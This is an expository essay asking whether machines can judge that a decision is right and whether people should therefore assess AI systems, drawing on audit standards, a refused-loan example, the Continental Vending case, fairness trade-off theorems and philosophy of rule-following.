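# Whether a machine can judge that an outcome is right, and whether people should therefore assess AI

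## Auditing, routine checks and the case for human assessors

AI assessment means examining an AI system, or something it has produced, to decide whether it is acceptable. The assessor can be a person or another machine. Lenders, employers, hospitals and governments use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, so somebody has to check those decisions. A common view is that people must do the checking, because a machine can tell whether a decision followed the rules but not whether it was right. Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from financial auditing, which has written standards on where auditors must use judgement.

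### What an auditor does

In an audit of financial statements, an accountant independent of a company examines the accounts its management has prepared and publishes an opinion on them. Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing. One of these, ISA 200, contains the definitions that the others rely on. Its current wording appears in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), which IAASA, the Irish audit regulator, issued in May 2026 with some national additions. According to that text, the purpose of an audit is to increase the confidence that investors, creditors and other users can have in the accounts.

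An audit opinion covers less than outsiders often suppose. The auditor states whether the accounts comply, "in all material respects", with the reporting framework, which is the set of accounting rules that applies to the company. For most general-purpose accounts, the auditor states whether they give a "true and fair view" in accordance with that framework. To give a fair view, management may have to disclose more than the rules specifically require or, in extremely rare circumstances, depart from a rule. The opinion gives no assurance that the company will survive or that its managers run it efficiently. Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance" about the accounts, which is high but not absolute, because most of the evidence available to them is persuasive rather than conclusive.

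Auditors use materiality to decide which errors matter. A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what the financial reporting framework requires. It is material if, alone or together with others, it "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users". This depends on the nature of the error as well as its size. In a company with sales of £2 billion, a £10,000 mistake in the stationery account would not affect users' decisions, but a hidden payment of £10,000 to the finance director might. ISA 200 sets no numerical threshold. Auditors judge what is material from the circumstances and from what they think users need to know.

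Professional scepticism means keeping a questioning mind, staying alert to signs of error or fraud, and assessing evidence critically. Auditors may accept records as genuine unless they have reason for doubt. But they should not accept weak evidence because they believe the managers are honest, even if experience supports that belief. For example, a material figure might rest on a single document, of a kind that is easy to falsify, in a company with other signs of fraud risk. A sceptical auditor would ask whether that document is enough. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, says in *Professional Skepticism in Going Concern & Fraud* (2025) that scepticism underpins professional judgement.

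ISA 200 defines professional judgement as applying "relevant training, knowledge and experience", within auditing, accounting and ethical standards, to decide what to do in a particular audit. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, expects auditors to use it in almost every key decision. They need it to set materiality, decide when they have enough evidence, and judge whether management's estimates are reasonable. Assessing the risk of misstatement is also "a matter of professional judgment, rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". But auditors must document their significant judgements well enough for an experienced auditor from outside the engagement to understand them, and they may not invoke judgement to defend a decision that the facts do not support. Outside auditing, including in the debate about AI, judgement has the broader meaning of deciding a particular case well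 when the rules do not settle it.

Much audit work needs very little judgement. A routine check is a test whose pass condition somebody fixed in advance. Two competent people checking whether an invoice matches a payment, for example, will agree. Estimates need more judgement. Suppose a customer is suing the company and the case will not reach court until next year. Management has to estimate the likely loss now and set aside an amount for it, which accountants call a provision. Several figures may be defensible. ISA 200 acknowledges that some items in the accounts vary within a range of acceptable judgements, and that further auditing cannot remove the variation. The auditor still has to say whether management's figure is reasonable, and to look for signs that management chose it to flatter the results.

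### What AI tools do in audits

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and generates new text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. An AI agent combines one or more language models with other software so that it can pursue a goal through several steps without a person directing each one. These definitions roughly follow *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, wrote for audit firms. One safeguard in the guidance is to have one model review another's work, after which the system can accept the work, reject it or pass it to a person. A model in that role is a machine evaluator, which researchers often call an "LLM judge", from "large language model". The reviewer can be the same model that did the original work, given a new prompt with different priorities.

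Audit firms have long used software to test more than a sample. An auditor working by hand might test sixty payments out of a million and draw a conclusion about the rest, whereas a program can go through all million and pick out the unusual ones. *Auditor's Professional Judgement and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in External Auditing* (Tashkovski and Zdolšek, 2026) describes the platforms that the largest firms have built to do this with AI. EY (2026), which announced in April that it was putting AI agents into every phase of its audits, processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of bookkeeping entries a year on one system, across 160,000 audits. However, the FRC points out that testing a whole population may yield less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional audit work on a sample would, and that there is no formula for weighing wider coverage against stronger evidence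 about each item.

Language models make it possible to automate reading as well. The FRC's guidance gives the example of an imagined firm auditing revenue. Auditors usually test a sample of the company's contracts, and the firm wants its sample to include the risky ones. A language model reads the contracts and extracts wording that may indicate a problem. Some of these indicators are unambiguous, such as a refund clause or a contract length above a set limit. Others need evaluation, such as whether the seller's obligations are distinct from one another and whether control passes to the customer over time. The model evaluates those too, with a separate prompt for each indicator. Another component turns the results into a risk score, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. The model's instructions are to ask for human judgement if it is not confident how a criterion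 applies.

The same imagined firm uses a model to summarise the minutes of each board meeting, look for themes that emerge only across the whole period, and combine the two with references to the original passages. The auditor must still read the minutes. The firm considered whether a more elaborate system might make this unnecessary, but was too unsure that current models would perform consistently enough. The guidance also covers a model that drafts the list of risks of material misstatement for an audit. A reviewer may then need to draw up a list independently and compare the two.

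That last example already has AI doing work that ISA 200 assigns to judgement. Companies and auditors may both use it for estimates too. *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that companies' use of AI has moved past operational and analytical tasks into the estimates and judgements that external auditors review. The FRC says that an audit tool may include components that estimate provisions. A company's AI could therefore produce the lawsuit figure, and the auditor's AI could be the first to challenge it. The FRC sees a risk that auditors will mistake the output of such tools for a conclusion when the firm meant it only to inform their own.

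KPMG has gone furthest in combining AI audit tasks into a whole audit. Over four months, a team of partners, managers and junior staff built a system of more than 100 agents, which audited an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized UK-listed companies (Daily Pioneer, November 2026, *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*). The agents worked alongside a conventional audit, so KPMG could compare the two (Umesh, 2026, *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*). The firm found that on some aspects of the client's finances the AI asked better questions than its own accountants and dug deeper (The Irish Times, 2026, *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness*). People still had to intervene. Also in November 2026, KPMG launched a platform in the United States on which agents run the workflow while auditors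 direct and review it (KPMG, 2026).

### Auditing with AI and auditing an AI

The phrase "AI audit" can mean an audit carried out by AI or an audit of an AI system. KPMG's agents carried out the first kind when they examined a set of accounts. Here, "AI assessment" means the second kind, in which the people examining the system may use no AI at all. They might ask, for example, whether a hospital's diagnostic software is safe to use or whether a recruiter's screening model treats applicants fairly.

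Part of the confusion arises because the same firms use AI in their audits and give assurance on clients' AI. EY announced its audit agents and new services for assuring clients' AI in the same press release. Auditing accounts that a company has prepared with the help of AI is a mixed case. The American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' body, deals with it in a practice aid described by Bacudo (2026) in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*. One part of the aid is about companies that use AI in their financial reporting, and the other is about auditors who use it in their own work. The auditor of a company that uses AI in its reporting still gives an opinion on the accounts, but may first have to find out whether that AI can be relied on.

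The two situations can also occur together, as when a machine evaluator grades the decisions of another AI system. The dispute is over whether that arrangement could ever be good enough. Financial auditing is relevant mainly because people and machines already share an assessor's work there.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide on personal loans, and its policy requires applicants to have been in their current job for at least twelve months. One applicant has been in hers for eight, having left a steady job for a better-paid one. The system refuses her the loan and gives her short time in the job as the reason.

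An assessor opens the file and finds that the data on income, debts, payment history and employment dates are complete and correct. The system applied the policy thresholds as written, since eight months is less than twelve. The reason it gave the applicant matches the file. These checks are routine, and a short program could run them all in a fraction of a second. They establish the decision's conformity, meaning its agreement with the stated rules and procedures.

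Was the refusal right?

The lender could put that question to a compliance officer, an outside auditor, or a machine evaluator given the file and a well-written prompt. Those who believe that people should do the assessing would rule out the machine evaluator, however well it had done on the routine checks.

### The argument in six premises

Sir Andrew Likierman of London Business School told a conference of auditors in 2026 that AI is "brilliant at helping us exercise judgement" but "cannot exercise judgement itself", in a speech reported in ICAEW's *Professional judgement in the age of AI* (2026). Adeel Ahmed, an audit manager, writes in ACCA's magazine that AI produces its responses from patterns and does not exercise professional scepticism, understand the client's particular circumstances or take responsibility for the conclusion. The FRC similarly writes in its guidance that language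 models reproduce patterns in language "without true understanding of meaning, context or logic". When it published the guidance, the regulator stated that the "human auditor is always accountable", in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026).

All of these remarks are about financial audits, and they leave several steps unstated. Written out in full and applied to AI assessment, the argument runs:

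1. Assessment asks whether outcomes are right, and conformity to the rules is not enough to show that they are.
2. Rules cannot settle whether an outcome is right. However detailed they become, they leave something over for judgement.
3. Machines cannot supply what the rules leave over.
4. Whoever assesses must be answerable, which means giving reasons for the verdict and bearing its consequences, and a machine cannot be answerable.
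5. People who are given the task of assessing do exercise judgement.
6. They keep the ability to do so when machines take over the routine checks.

Therefore people should assess AI systems.

Premises 1 to 3 form one argument, which fails if any of them is false. In the loan case, they are that the lender owes the applicant a right decision, that the twelve-month rule cannot guarantee one, and that no machine evaluator can make up for that. Premise 4 supports the same conclusion separately. It would exclude a machine evaluator even if its verdicts on refused loans were better than any person's, because the applicant would have nobody to hold responsible for the verdict. The human assessor's job also differs between the two arguments. A person has to work out whether the refusal was right if machines cannot judge, but might leave that to a machine and sign off on the result if the only problem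 is that machines cannot answer for a verdict.

The last two premises are about people, and people who make the argument tend to take them for granted. Even if no machine has judgement, a compliance officer with two hundred refusals to review in a morning may just glance at the file and click "approve". Having that officer assess the case would then do little for the applicant. Premise 6 also involves time. Auditors have traditionally learned their trade by doing the routine checks that software now performs. The FRC's guidance mentions the erosion of human expertise as a risk to firms but does not discuss it further.

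Each of the six needs its own test, some mainly by philosophical argument and others by experiment. They follow in order, beginning with what it would mean for the refusal to be right.

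## What it means for an outcome to be right

Premise 1, that conformity is not enough to show an outcome is right, seems obvious in the case of the refused loan, because the applicant is unlikely to be complaining that somebody misread her file. But people who ask whether a decision was "right" sometimes mean only whether its prediction came true, and a machine is much more likely to be able to answer that question than the wider one.

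### Conformity, accuracy and rightness

The routine checks have already shown that the refusal conforms to the lender's rules. Accuracy means matching a fact that somebody can check later. Lenders ask about time in a job because they expect people who have just moved to miss more payments, so the twelve-month rule is a crude forecast. If this applicant would have repaid, the forecast was inaccurate in her case, but nobody will find out, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. The lender could estimate the default rate for people with short job histories by approving a random sample of those it would normally refuse, but it still would not know whether she would have repaid.

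Whether an outcome is right depends on everything that bears on what ought to have happened. For the loan, that includes the chance of default, but also why the applicant changed jobs, how much the lender stood to lose and how the refusal harmed her.

A decision can have one of these properties and lack the others. A clerk who misreads a date and refuses somebody who would have defaulted has broken the policy but made an accurate forecast. A lender might buy applicants' medical records, write a policy that allows their use, and predict defaults very well with them, but many people would still think it wrong to refuse a loan on that basis. An approval can be right and turn out badly, as when a borrower with a strong application loses her job a month later.

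Rightness involves more than accuracy, though people may be tempted to use accuracy in its place because they can measure it. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects to this substitution in a lecture on AI in the courts (Tasioulas, 2023, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*). A judge deciding on bail weighs the risk that the defendant will abscond or reoffend, but also the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants. Some arguments that algorithms do better than judges are based only on the risk. Tasioulas says the problem in those arguments has been "altered to suit the tool".

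In lending, people can disagree even about how much accuracy should matter. Susienka points out in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a bank may decide its main aim is to avoid bad loans, and accept that it will turn away some low-risk borrowers. If the applicant is one of them, the bank's system is working as intended when it refuses her, and an assessor who reports an error has misunderstood its purpose. Repayment records can't settle whether it is right for the bank to have that purpose if it means refusing applicants like her.

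### The Continental Vending case

In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a US appeals court had to decide whether auditors could be guilty of certifying misleading accounts when leaders of their profession testified that the disputed disclosures met the profession's standards. Judge Friendly wrote the opinion.

Harold Roth was president of Continental Vending Machine Corporation and supervised an affiliate, Valley Commercial Corporation. Continental lent money to Valley, and Valley lent it to Roth, who used it to finance his stock market dealings. By the end of the 1962 financial year, Valley owed Continental about $3.5 million. Before signing off the accounts, the auditors learned that Valley could not repay Continental because Roth could not repay Valley. Roth and his family put up securities as collateral, but about 80% of these were shares and convertible bonds of Continental itself, so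 the collateral would lose its value just when Continental most needed it.

A footnote in the accounts described the debt, less what Continental owed Valley, as secured by "certain marketable securities" worth more than the net amount. It did not mention Roth's borrowing, whose securities they were, or that the debt had since grown to $3.9 million. The auditors valued the collateral at $2,978,000 on 15 February 1963, and the company mailed its annual report on 20 February. On 25 February the collateral was worth $395,000, and Continental went bankrupt soon afterwards.

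The government prosecuted three of the auditors. Eight eminent accountants testified in their defense that, apart from one error, the footnote was consistent with generally accepted accounting principles, the conventions US companies use to prepare accounts. The error was to subtract Continental's own debt to Valley, which was improper because Valley had pledged Continental's notes to its banks. Seven of the eight thought it would have been inappropriate to disclose Roth's borrowing at all.

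The defendants wanted the judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if the accounts failed to present the company's position fairly *according to those principles*. He refused, and told the jurors that the "critical test" was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's financial position. Proof that the auditors had followed accepted standards was evidence that "may be very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive" on whether they had acted in good faith and whether the accounts were misleading. The jury convicted all three, and the appeals court upheld the convictions. Friendly reasoned that accounting principles cover the usual case, where an accountant has no reason to doubt that the company's affairs are honest. These auditors knew that the president was diverting the company's money.

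The judgment supports premise 1, but not completely. Because of the subtraction error, the accounts did not fully conform even on the defence's evidence. The charge was criminal, so much of the argument was about what the auditors knew and intended. Friendly said the jury did not have to accept the accountants' expert view of what mattered, "at least not when" the accountants could cite no specific rule and were relying on their opinion that the auditors had judged honestly. He did not say what should happen when a specific rule clearly permits an omission that misleads.

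Mano and Mouritsen argue in *Enron And Continental Vending* that when auditors write that accounts are "fairly presented" in accordance with accounting principles, they are saying both that the accounts are fair and that they follow the principles. On the rival reading, accounts that follow the principles are fair by definition. Mano and Mouritsen think the profession had slipped into this reading by 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed. That year, an Enron spokeswoman defended the company's barely readable accounts by saying that they complied with reporting requirements.

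### The true and fair override

International accounting standards address the situation the court left open, where following a clear rule would produce a misleading result. Paragraph 19 of IAS 1, which the standard-setters are moving to IAS 8, covers the "extremely rare circumstances" in which complying with a requirement would mislead readers so badly that it would defeat the purpose of the accounts. The company must then depart from the requirement, unless its regulatory framework prohibits this. Accountants call this the true and fair override. The IFRS Foundation's *Fair Presentation and Compliance with IFRS Accounting Standards* includes this text, but also the presumption that accounts are fair if they apply the standards, with extra disclosure where necessary.

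Under the presumption and the override together, conformity is strong evidence of a fair result, but other evidence can defeat it. The trial judge in *Simon* treated conformity in much the same way, and it is sensible to treat the lender's policy this way too. An assessor who finds that the system applied the policy correctly has a reason to think the refusal was right, but the explanation for the applicant's short time in her job may outweigh it.

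The override is itself a rule, so in a sense a company that uses it is still conforming. But the rule only directs managers to depart from a requirement when compliance would mislead, and they have to work out for themselves when that is. Premise 2 concerns whether more detailed rules could determine this for them.

### A choice that measurement leaves open

The question of whether an outcome is right arises in ordinary cases of AI assessment, even when the assessor has perfect data, although accounting can make it seem to arise only in rare exceptions.

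Suppose the lender replaces its policy with a model that predicts defaults, and refuses everyone the model rates as high risk. An assessor wants to know whether it treats younger and older applicants equally. Four quantities matter, and the assessor can work out each of them separately for each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who would default if they got a loan.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
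- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the model refuses.

The four are tied together. In a group of *N* applicants, *Np* would default, and the model refuses *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. For each defaulter it refuses, it also refuses (1 − PPV)/PPV good payers on average. Multiplying these gives the number of good payers refused, and dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) good payers in the group gives the false positive rate:

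$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Now let the model have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, so that it is equally precise for young and old and misses the same share of defaulters. Suppose 20% of the younger applicants would default and 10% of the older ones. The false positive rate for the younger group is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5.0%. For the older group it is 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 2.2%. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the numbers are:

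| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
| Would repay | 800 | 900 |
| Defaulters refused | 160 | 80 |
| Good payers refused | 40 | 20 |
| Refusals that are correct (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Good payers who are refused (FPR) | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The lender can correctly say that refusals are equally accurate for both age groups, since four out of five refused applicants in each group would have defaulted. A younger applicant who would have repaid is also correct if she replies that she was more than twice as likely to be refused as an equally reliable older applicant.

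The lender could try to equalise the error rates. If it keeps the false negative rate at 20% and lets the older group's false positive rate rise to 5%, it refuses 45 good older payers instead of 20. Only 64% of its refusals in that group are correct, and no younger applicant is better off. Or it could hold precision at 80% and bring the younger group's false positive rate down to 2.2%, but it could then refuse only about 71 of the 200 younger defaulters, instead of 160. Equal precision and equal error rates are compatible only if the two groups default at the same rate, or if the model never refuses a good payer.

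*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this formula to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica journalists found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have received a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differed so much, equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

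The problem also arises when a system gives each person a probability instead of a yes-or-no decision. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) sets three conditions for such scores. First, in each group, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk should turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for other scores. Second, people who will have the outcome should get the same average score whichever group they belong to. Third, the same should be true of people who will not have the outcome. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those cases.

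This is stronger evidence for premise 1 than *Simon*, because it does not depend on anyone hiding anything. An assessor can know every rate exactly and still have to decide which inequality is acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend an answer, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one". The question of who is entitled to choose belongs with answerability.

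The theorem gives human assessors no advantage, though. It holds however the scores are produced, so a panel of experienced loan officers would face the same conflict as the model. Once somebody has chosen a criterion, say by writing equal precision into the lender's policy, checking the model against it is routine. The lender might need to make that choice only once for a million loans, which is a smaller role for judgement than people who argue for human assessors usually have in mind. But the group rates don't show whether it was right to refuse a particular applicant, such as the one who had just moved to a better-paid job.

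### Where conformity is all there is

Sometimes an outcome is right simply because of how it came about. John Rawls called this pure procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and illustrated it with gambling. If the players join freely, the bets are fair and nobody cheats, then whatever each of them holds at the end is fair, because there is no other standard for it to meet. A criminal trial does have a separate standard, which is that the guilty and only the guilty are convicted, so a court can follow every rule and still get the wrong result by convicting an innocent person.

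Some automated decisions are like that. Suppose a school has more equally qualified applicants than places, and uses software to draw lots. If the draw was honest and included every eligible child, it makes no sense to ask whether the right children got places. Premise 1 is false of such a system, and a machine evaluator that could verify both conditions could assess it completely.

The lender might argue that its loans are the same, because it owes nobody a loan and applied a lawful policy to everyone alike. Applying one policy to everyone does have a real benefit. Tasioulas repeats an example from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in which one US judge admitted 5% of asylum seekers and another admitted 88%. If assessors set aside the twelve-month rule whenever a refusal struck them as harsh, borrowers' outcomes might likewise depend on who assessed them.

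Still, the loan resembles the trial more than the bet. The lender adopted its rule to find people who would repay, so everyone, including the lender, can criticise the results by that standard. If the rule kept turning away excellent borrowers, the lender would have a reason to change it, whereas a school would have no reason to change its draw because of who won. So premise 1 holds for the loan, though an assessor deciding what was right must also weigh consistency.

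Conformity can also be the only question because the assessor has agreed to check nothing else. In work called agreed-upon procedures, accountants carry out the checks a client has specified and report the findings without giving an opinion. Much of what people call AI auditing is similarly limited in scope, even when its subject is ethics. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process that assesses whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with predefined ethics principles. An auditor might confirm that a lender tested its model for bias, as its principles require, without asking whether that test was the right one.

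The argument from premises 1 to 3 does not apply to work like this. If people must do it, the reason has to be premise 4, that somebody must answer for the report. Readers may mistake a report on process for a verdict on results. Mökander warns that, without a shared understanding of what such audits involve, they may give "a false sense of security". Friendly raised the same concern in *Simon*. He wrote that the public's reliance on an auditor's certificate would be "a snare and a delusion" if the certificate did not at least imply that, so far as the accountants knew, insiders had not looted the company. On this view, assessors who know that people will rely on their assessment for more than conformity cannot limit their task to conformity just by defining it narrowly.

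### What would make the answer true

If the assessor does have to say whether the refusal was right, it matters what kind of claim that is. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about and whether anything makes them true. Its main theories imply different tasks for a machine evaluator, but under most of them the machine has some way of doing the task.

Moral realists hold that some facts about what ought to happen do not depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, the refusal could be wrong even though the lender, the regulator and the public all accept it. A machine might track such facts, and realism does not imply that only people can. It could learn from many cases on which thoughtful people agree and extend the pattern to new ones.

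It is hard to know what a machine evaluator has learned. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. An evaluator could similarly learn to detect something that usually accompanies wrong refusals, and fail in cases where the two don't occur together. A lender can eventually check a forecast of default against what the borrower did, but no later event reveals that a refusal was wrong. The evaluator's verdicts can therefore be compared only with other verdicts and with the arguments for them. The same is true of people's verdicts. American lenders once commonly refused married women credit without a husband's signature, and many loan officers presumably thought that proper. A model trained on their decisions would have learned to judge as they did.

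Other theories tie rightness to attitudes. On a simple subjectivist view, someone who calls the refusal wrong is reporting that some person or group disapproves of it. The claim depends on whose disapproval counts, since the lender's managers and its rejected applicants are unlikely to feel the same. Once the group is specified, the claim is an empirical one about what those people think, and a machine with good survey data might assess it better than a compliance officer relying mostly on personal reactions. Expressivists think that someone who calls the refusal wrong is expressing disapproval rather than describing anyone's. A machine could then predict the verdicts people would give, but whether it could give one of its own depends on whether it has attitudes to express. This is close to the question of whether judgement requires caring about the result.

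A third family of theories appeals to agreement. For T. M. Scanlon, roughly, an act is wrong if any set of principles that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. The applicant might reject a principle that lets lenders ignore why a person changed jobs. The lender might reject one that obliges it to investigate every job change, given what that would cost. A language model can at least attempt this reasoning and set out the objections of people nobody has consulted. But if the agreement has to be real, simulating it is not enough. Rawls made the corresponding point about gambling. A fair procedure makes the result fair only if people actually carry it out, so nobody can settle a bet by calculating how it would probably have gone.

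Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, think that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts of a kind that does not exist. If so, no refusal is ever right or wrong in the sense premise 1 requires, and assessors can check only conformity, accuracy and whether a refusal serves whatever aims an institution has adopted. That would remove the reason for thinking machines inadequate, because human assessors would have nothing more to find than machines would.

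Whichever theory is correct, there may be more than one right answer. Tasioulas argues that when several values bear on a decision, a limited number of solutions may be equally eligible, with none of them best. Differences among judges that look like noise may then be reasonable disagreement, although this is hard to believe when one asylum judge admits 5% of applicants and another admits 88%, unless they heard very different cases. Auditors similarly accept a range of reasonable figures for a lawsuit provision. If approving and refusing the loan were both within the acceptable range, a machine evaluator's disagreement with a human reviewer would not in itself be a mistake. But each would have to identify the limits of that range, and the twelve-month rule doesn't help with that.

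## Whether judgement can be reduced to rules

Premise 2 is that rules cannot settle whether an outcome is right, however detailed they become. The lender could test this by adding an exception to its policy for applicants who had left a steady job for a better-paid one. The woman it refused would then get her loan. But then somebody would apply whose better-paid job was with a start-up about to run out of money, and the lender would need an exception to the exception. Some philosophers argue that the exceptions never end because no rule can determine its own application. Others argue that however a rule is written, following it will sometimes be a mistake.

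### A rule for applying rules

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument about application in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defines judgement there as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule, and denies that logic could supply rules for doing so. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule covers a kind of case. To use it, somebody has to decide whether the case at hand is of that kind.
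2. Suppose another rule tells them how to decide. That rule also covers a kind of case, so they have to decide whether this is one.
3. Adding more rules raises the same problem each time.
4. People do apply rules, without working through an endless series first. At some point, then, they apply a rule with no further rule to guide them.

Suppose an applicant has worked at the same desk for five years, but another company bought her employer six months ago and gave her a new contract. Has she been in her current job for five years or six months? The lender could add that a job continues through a takeover if the duties stay substantially the same. If she was promoted at the time, somebody has to decide whether her duties stayed similar enough. A definition of "substantially the same" would contain words that somebody would also have to apply.

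Kant concluded that judgement is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A doctor, a judge or a ruler may know excellent rules, even well enough to teach them, and still apply them badly. The cause may be a lack of natural ability, which Kant thought incurable, or too little training through examples and practice. Examples sharpen judgement, he thought, but few fit a rule exactly, and people who rely on them get used to treating principles as formulas. He called examples the "go-cart of judgment", after the wheeled frame in which infants learned to walk.

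The argument is sound, but it applies to easy cases as much as to hard ones. A clerk who matches an invoice to a payment also applies a rule without a further rule for how to apply it. In Kant's sense, even routine checks take judgement when a person does them, but a short program can do them too. The program avoids the regress because it does not interpret its instructions. An instruction to compare 8 with 12 triggers a chain of electrical events in a machine that engineers built to respond that way. Somebody has already turned the applicant's working life into the number 8, and any difficulty about a takeover would have come up at that point.

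So following a rule must eventually depend on something other than another rule. In people that may be a talent, but in a computer it is a circuit, and the regress argument gives no reason to think it must be a talent.

### Going on in the same way

Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point about teaching arithmetic in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher writes out a series of numbers and a pupil has to continue it. The pupil may write digits at random, or make a systematic mistake, such as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. The teacher can explain again, but the effect of any explanation depends on the pupil's reaction. A formula doesn't remove the difficulty, because people can imagine more than one way of applying it. Somebody could write down the intended way as another formula, but Wittgenstein says this "does not get us any further".

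Examples leave even more open than formulas do. In one of Wittgenstein's cases, somebody writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and an onlooker suddenly sees how to go on. The onlooker has perhaps thought of $n^2 + n - 1$, which gives 41 as the next number. But the following formula fits the first five numbers just as well:

$$n^2 + n - 1 + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)$$

The long product is zero for each of the first five places and 120 for the sixth, so the next number is 161. This continuation is consistent with the five numbers, though most people would find it perverse.

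The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Saul Kripke's 1982 book as the most widely discussed commentary on these remarks. Kripke imagines somebody who has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition for smaller numbers but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. All the person's past answers are consistent with that. The sceptic then argues that no other fact about the person rules it out either, so there may be no fact about what anyone means by a word.

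Wittgenstein's own response was that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it. They acquire this grasp through training in a shared practice and show it in what they do. This fits the lender's staff quite well. They agree on what "current job" means because they have handled similar files, and they start to disagree over files unlike any they have seen.

If competence with a rule consists in treating new cases as other trained people do, a machine that treated them the same way would seem to be competent too. Defenders of human assessors may object that the machine only behaves as though it were following the rule. But Kripke's sceptic doesn't support this objection, because he raises the same doubt about people. A loan officer's past decisions, like a model's, are compatible with some bizarre rule.

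### When the rule is wrong for the case

The refused applicant's difficulty differs from that of the woman whose employer changed hands. The rule clearly applies to the applicant, since eight months is less than twelve, but she objects that it shouldn't have decided the matter.

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses equity, which corrects a law where it gives the wrong result. He argues that laws have to be general, but that on some subjects no general statement is correct. The lawmaker therefore settles for what holds in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle doesn't blame the lawmaker for this, since human affairs are irregular. When an exception arises, the right course is to say "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". He compares such a decision to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape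 of the stone.

An equitable assessor would ask what the people who wrote the lending policy would have decided about somebody who left a steady job for a better-paid one. They wanted borrowers with reliable incomes, so they would probably have approved her. But this is a question about their intentions, which the assessor might answer by asking them. A machine evaluator with access to the policy's drafts and meeting minutes could also make a reasonable guess. Equity doesn't guarantee a right outcome either, since the policy's writers may have had bad aims. Aristotle places equity above the law as written, but not above justice itself.

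Seeing that a case is exceptional takes *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what is good for people and act accordingly. In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that it requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Somebody who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than somebody who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Young people can be excellent at geometry but not practically wise, because only long experience makes particulars familiar. In the end, the wise person perceives what a situation requires, somewhat as one sees that a figure is a triangle.

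Parts of this account fit a machine fairly well. The person who recommends chicken has no theory, only a correct belief about a familiar case, and a model trained on millions of files has processed many cases, though only in written form. Aristotle even mentions that people credit some animals with practical wisdom because they show foresight about their own lives. But he also ties practical wisdom to wanting the right things, and he denies that a clever bad man deliberates well when he works out exactly how to get what he wants.

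Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023), in *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, apply this tradition to automated decisions. The elements are not-knowing, emotions, sensory perception, experience, intuition, theoretical knowledge and technical skill. They conclude that most of these cannot transfer to AI. Not-knowing means staying open to what one may have missed, as when a good emergency nurse remembers that a routine complaint can hide something serious. They argue that an automated system cannot do this because it needs known data and fixed goals.

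That is a fair description of a program that scores a fixed set of fields, but it fits a language model less well. A model can read the applicant's file, point out that it doesn't explain her change of job, and ask for an explanation. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably models do this. The claim about goals is also too strong. The nurse notices a hidden illness because she has kept to her ultimate goal of making the patient well, so she doesn't have to change that goal to notice it.

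### Determining and reflective judgement

Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), defines judgement more broadly, as thinking of a particular thing as contained under something universal. In determining judgement, a person already has the rule, principle or law and places the case under it. Reflective judgement applies where "only the particular be given for which the universal has to be found". The translation that Hannah Ginsborg quotes in *Thinking the particular as contained under the universal* (2006) uses "determining" and "reflecting", while an older one uses "determinant" and "reflective".

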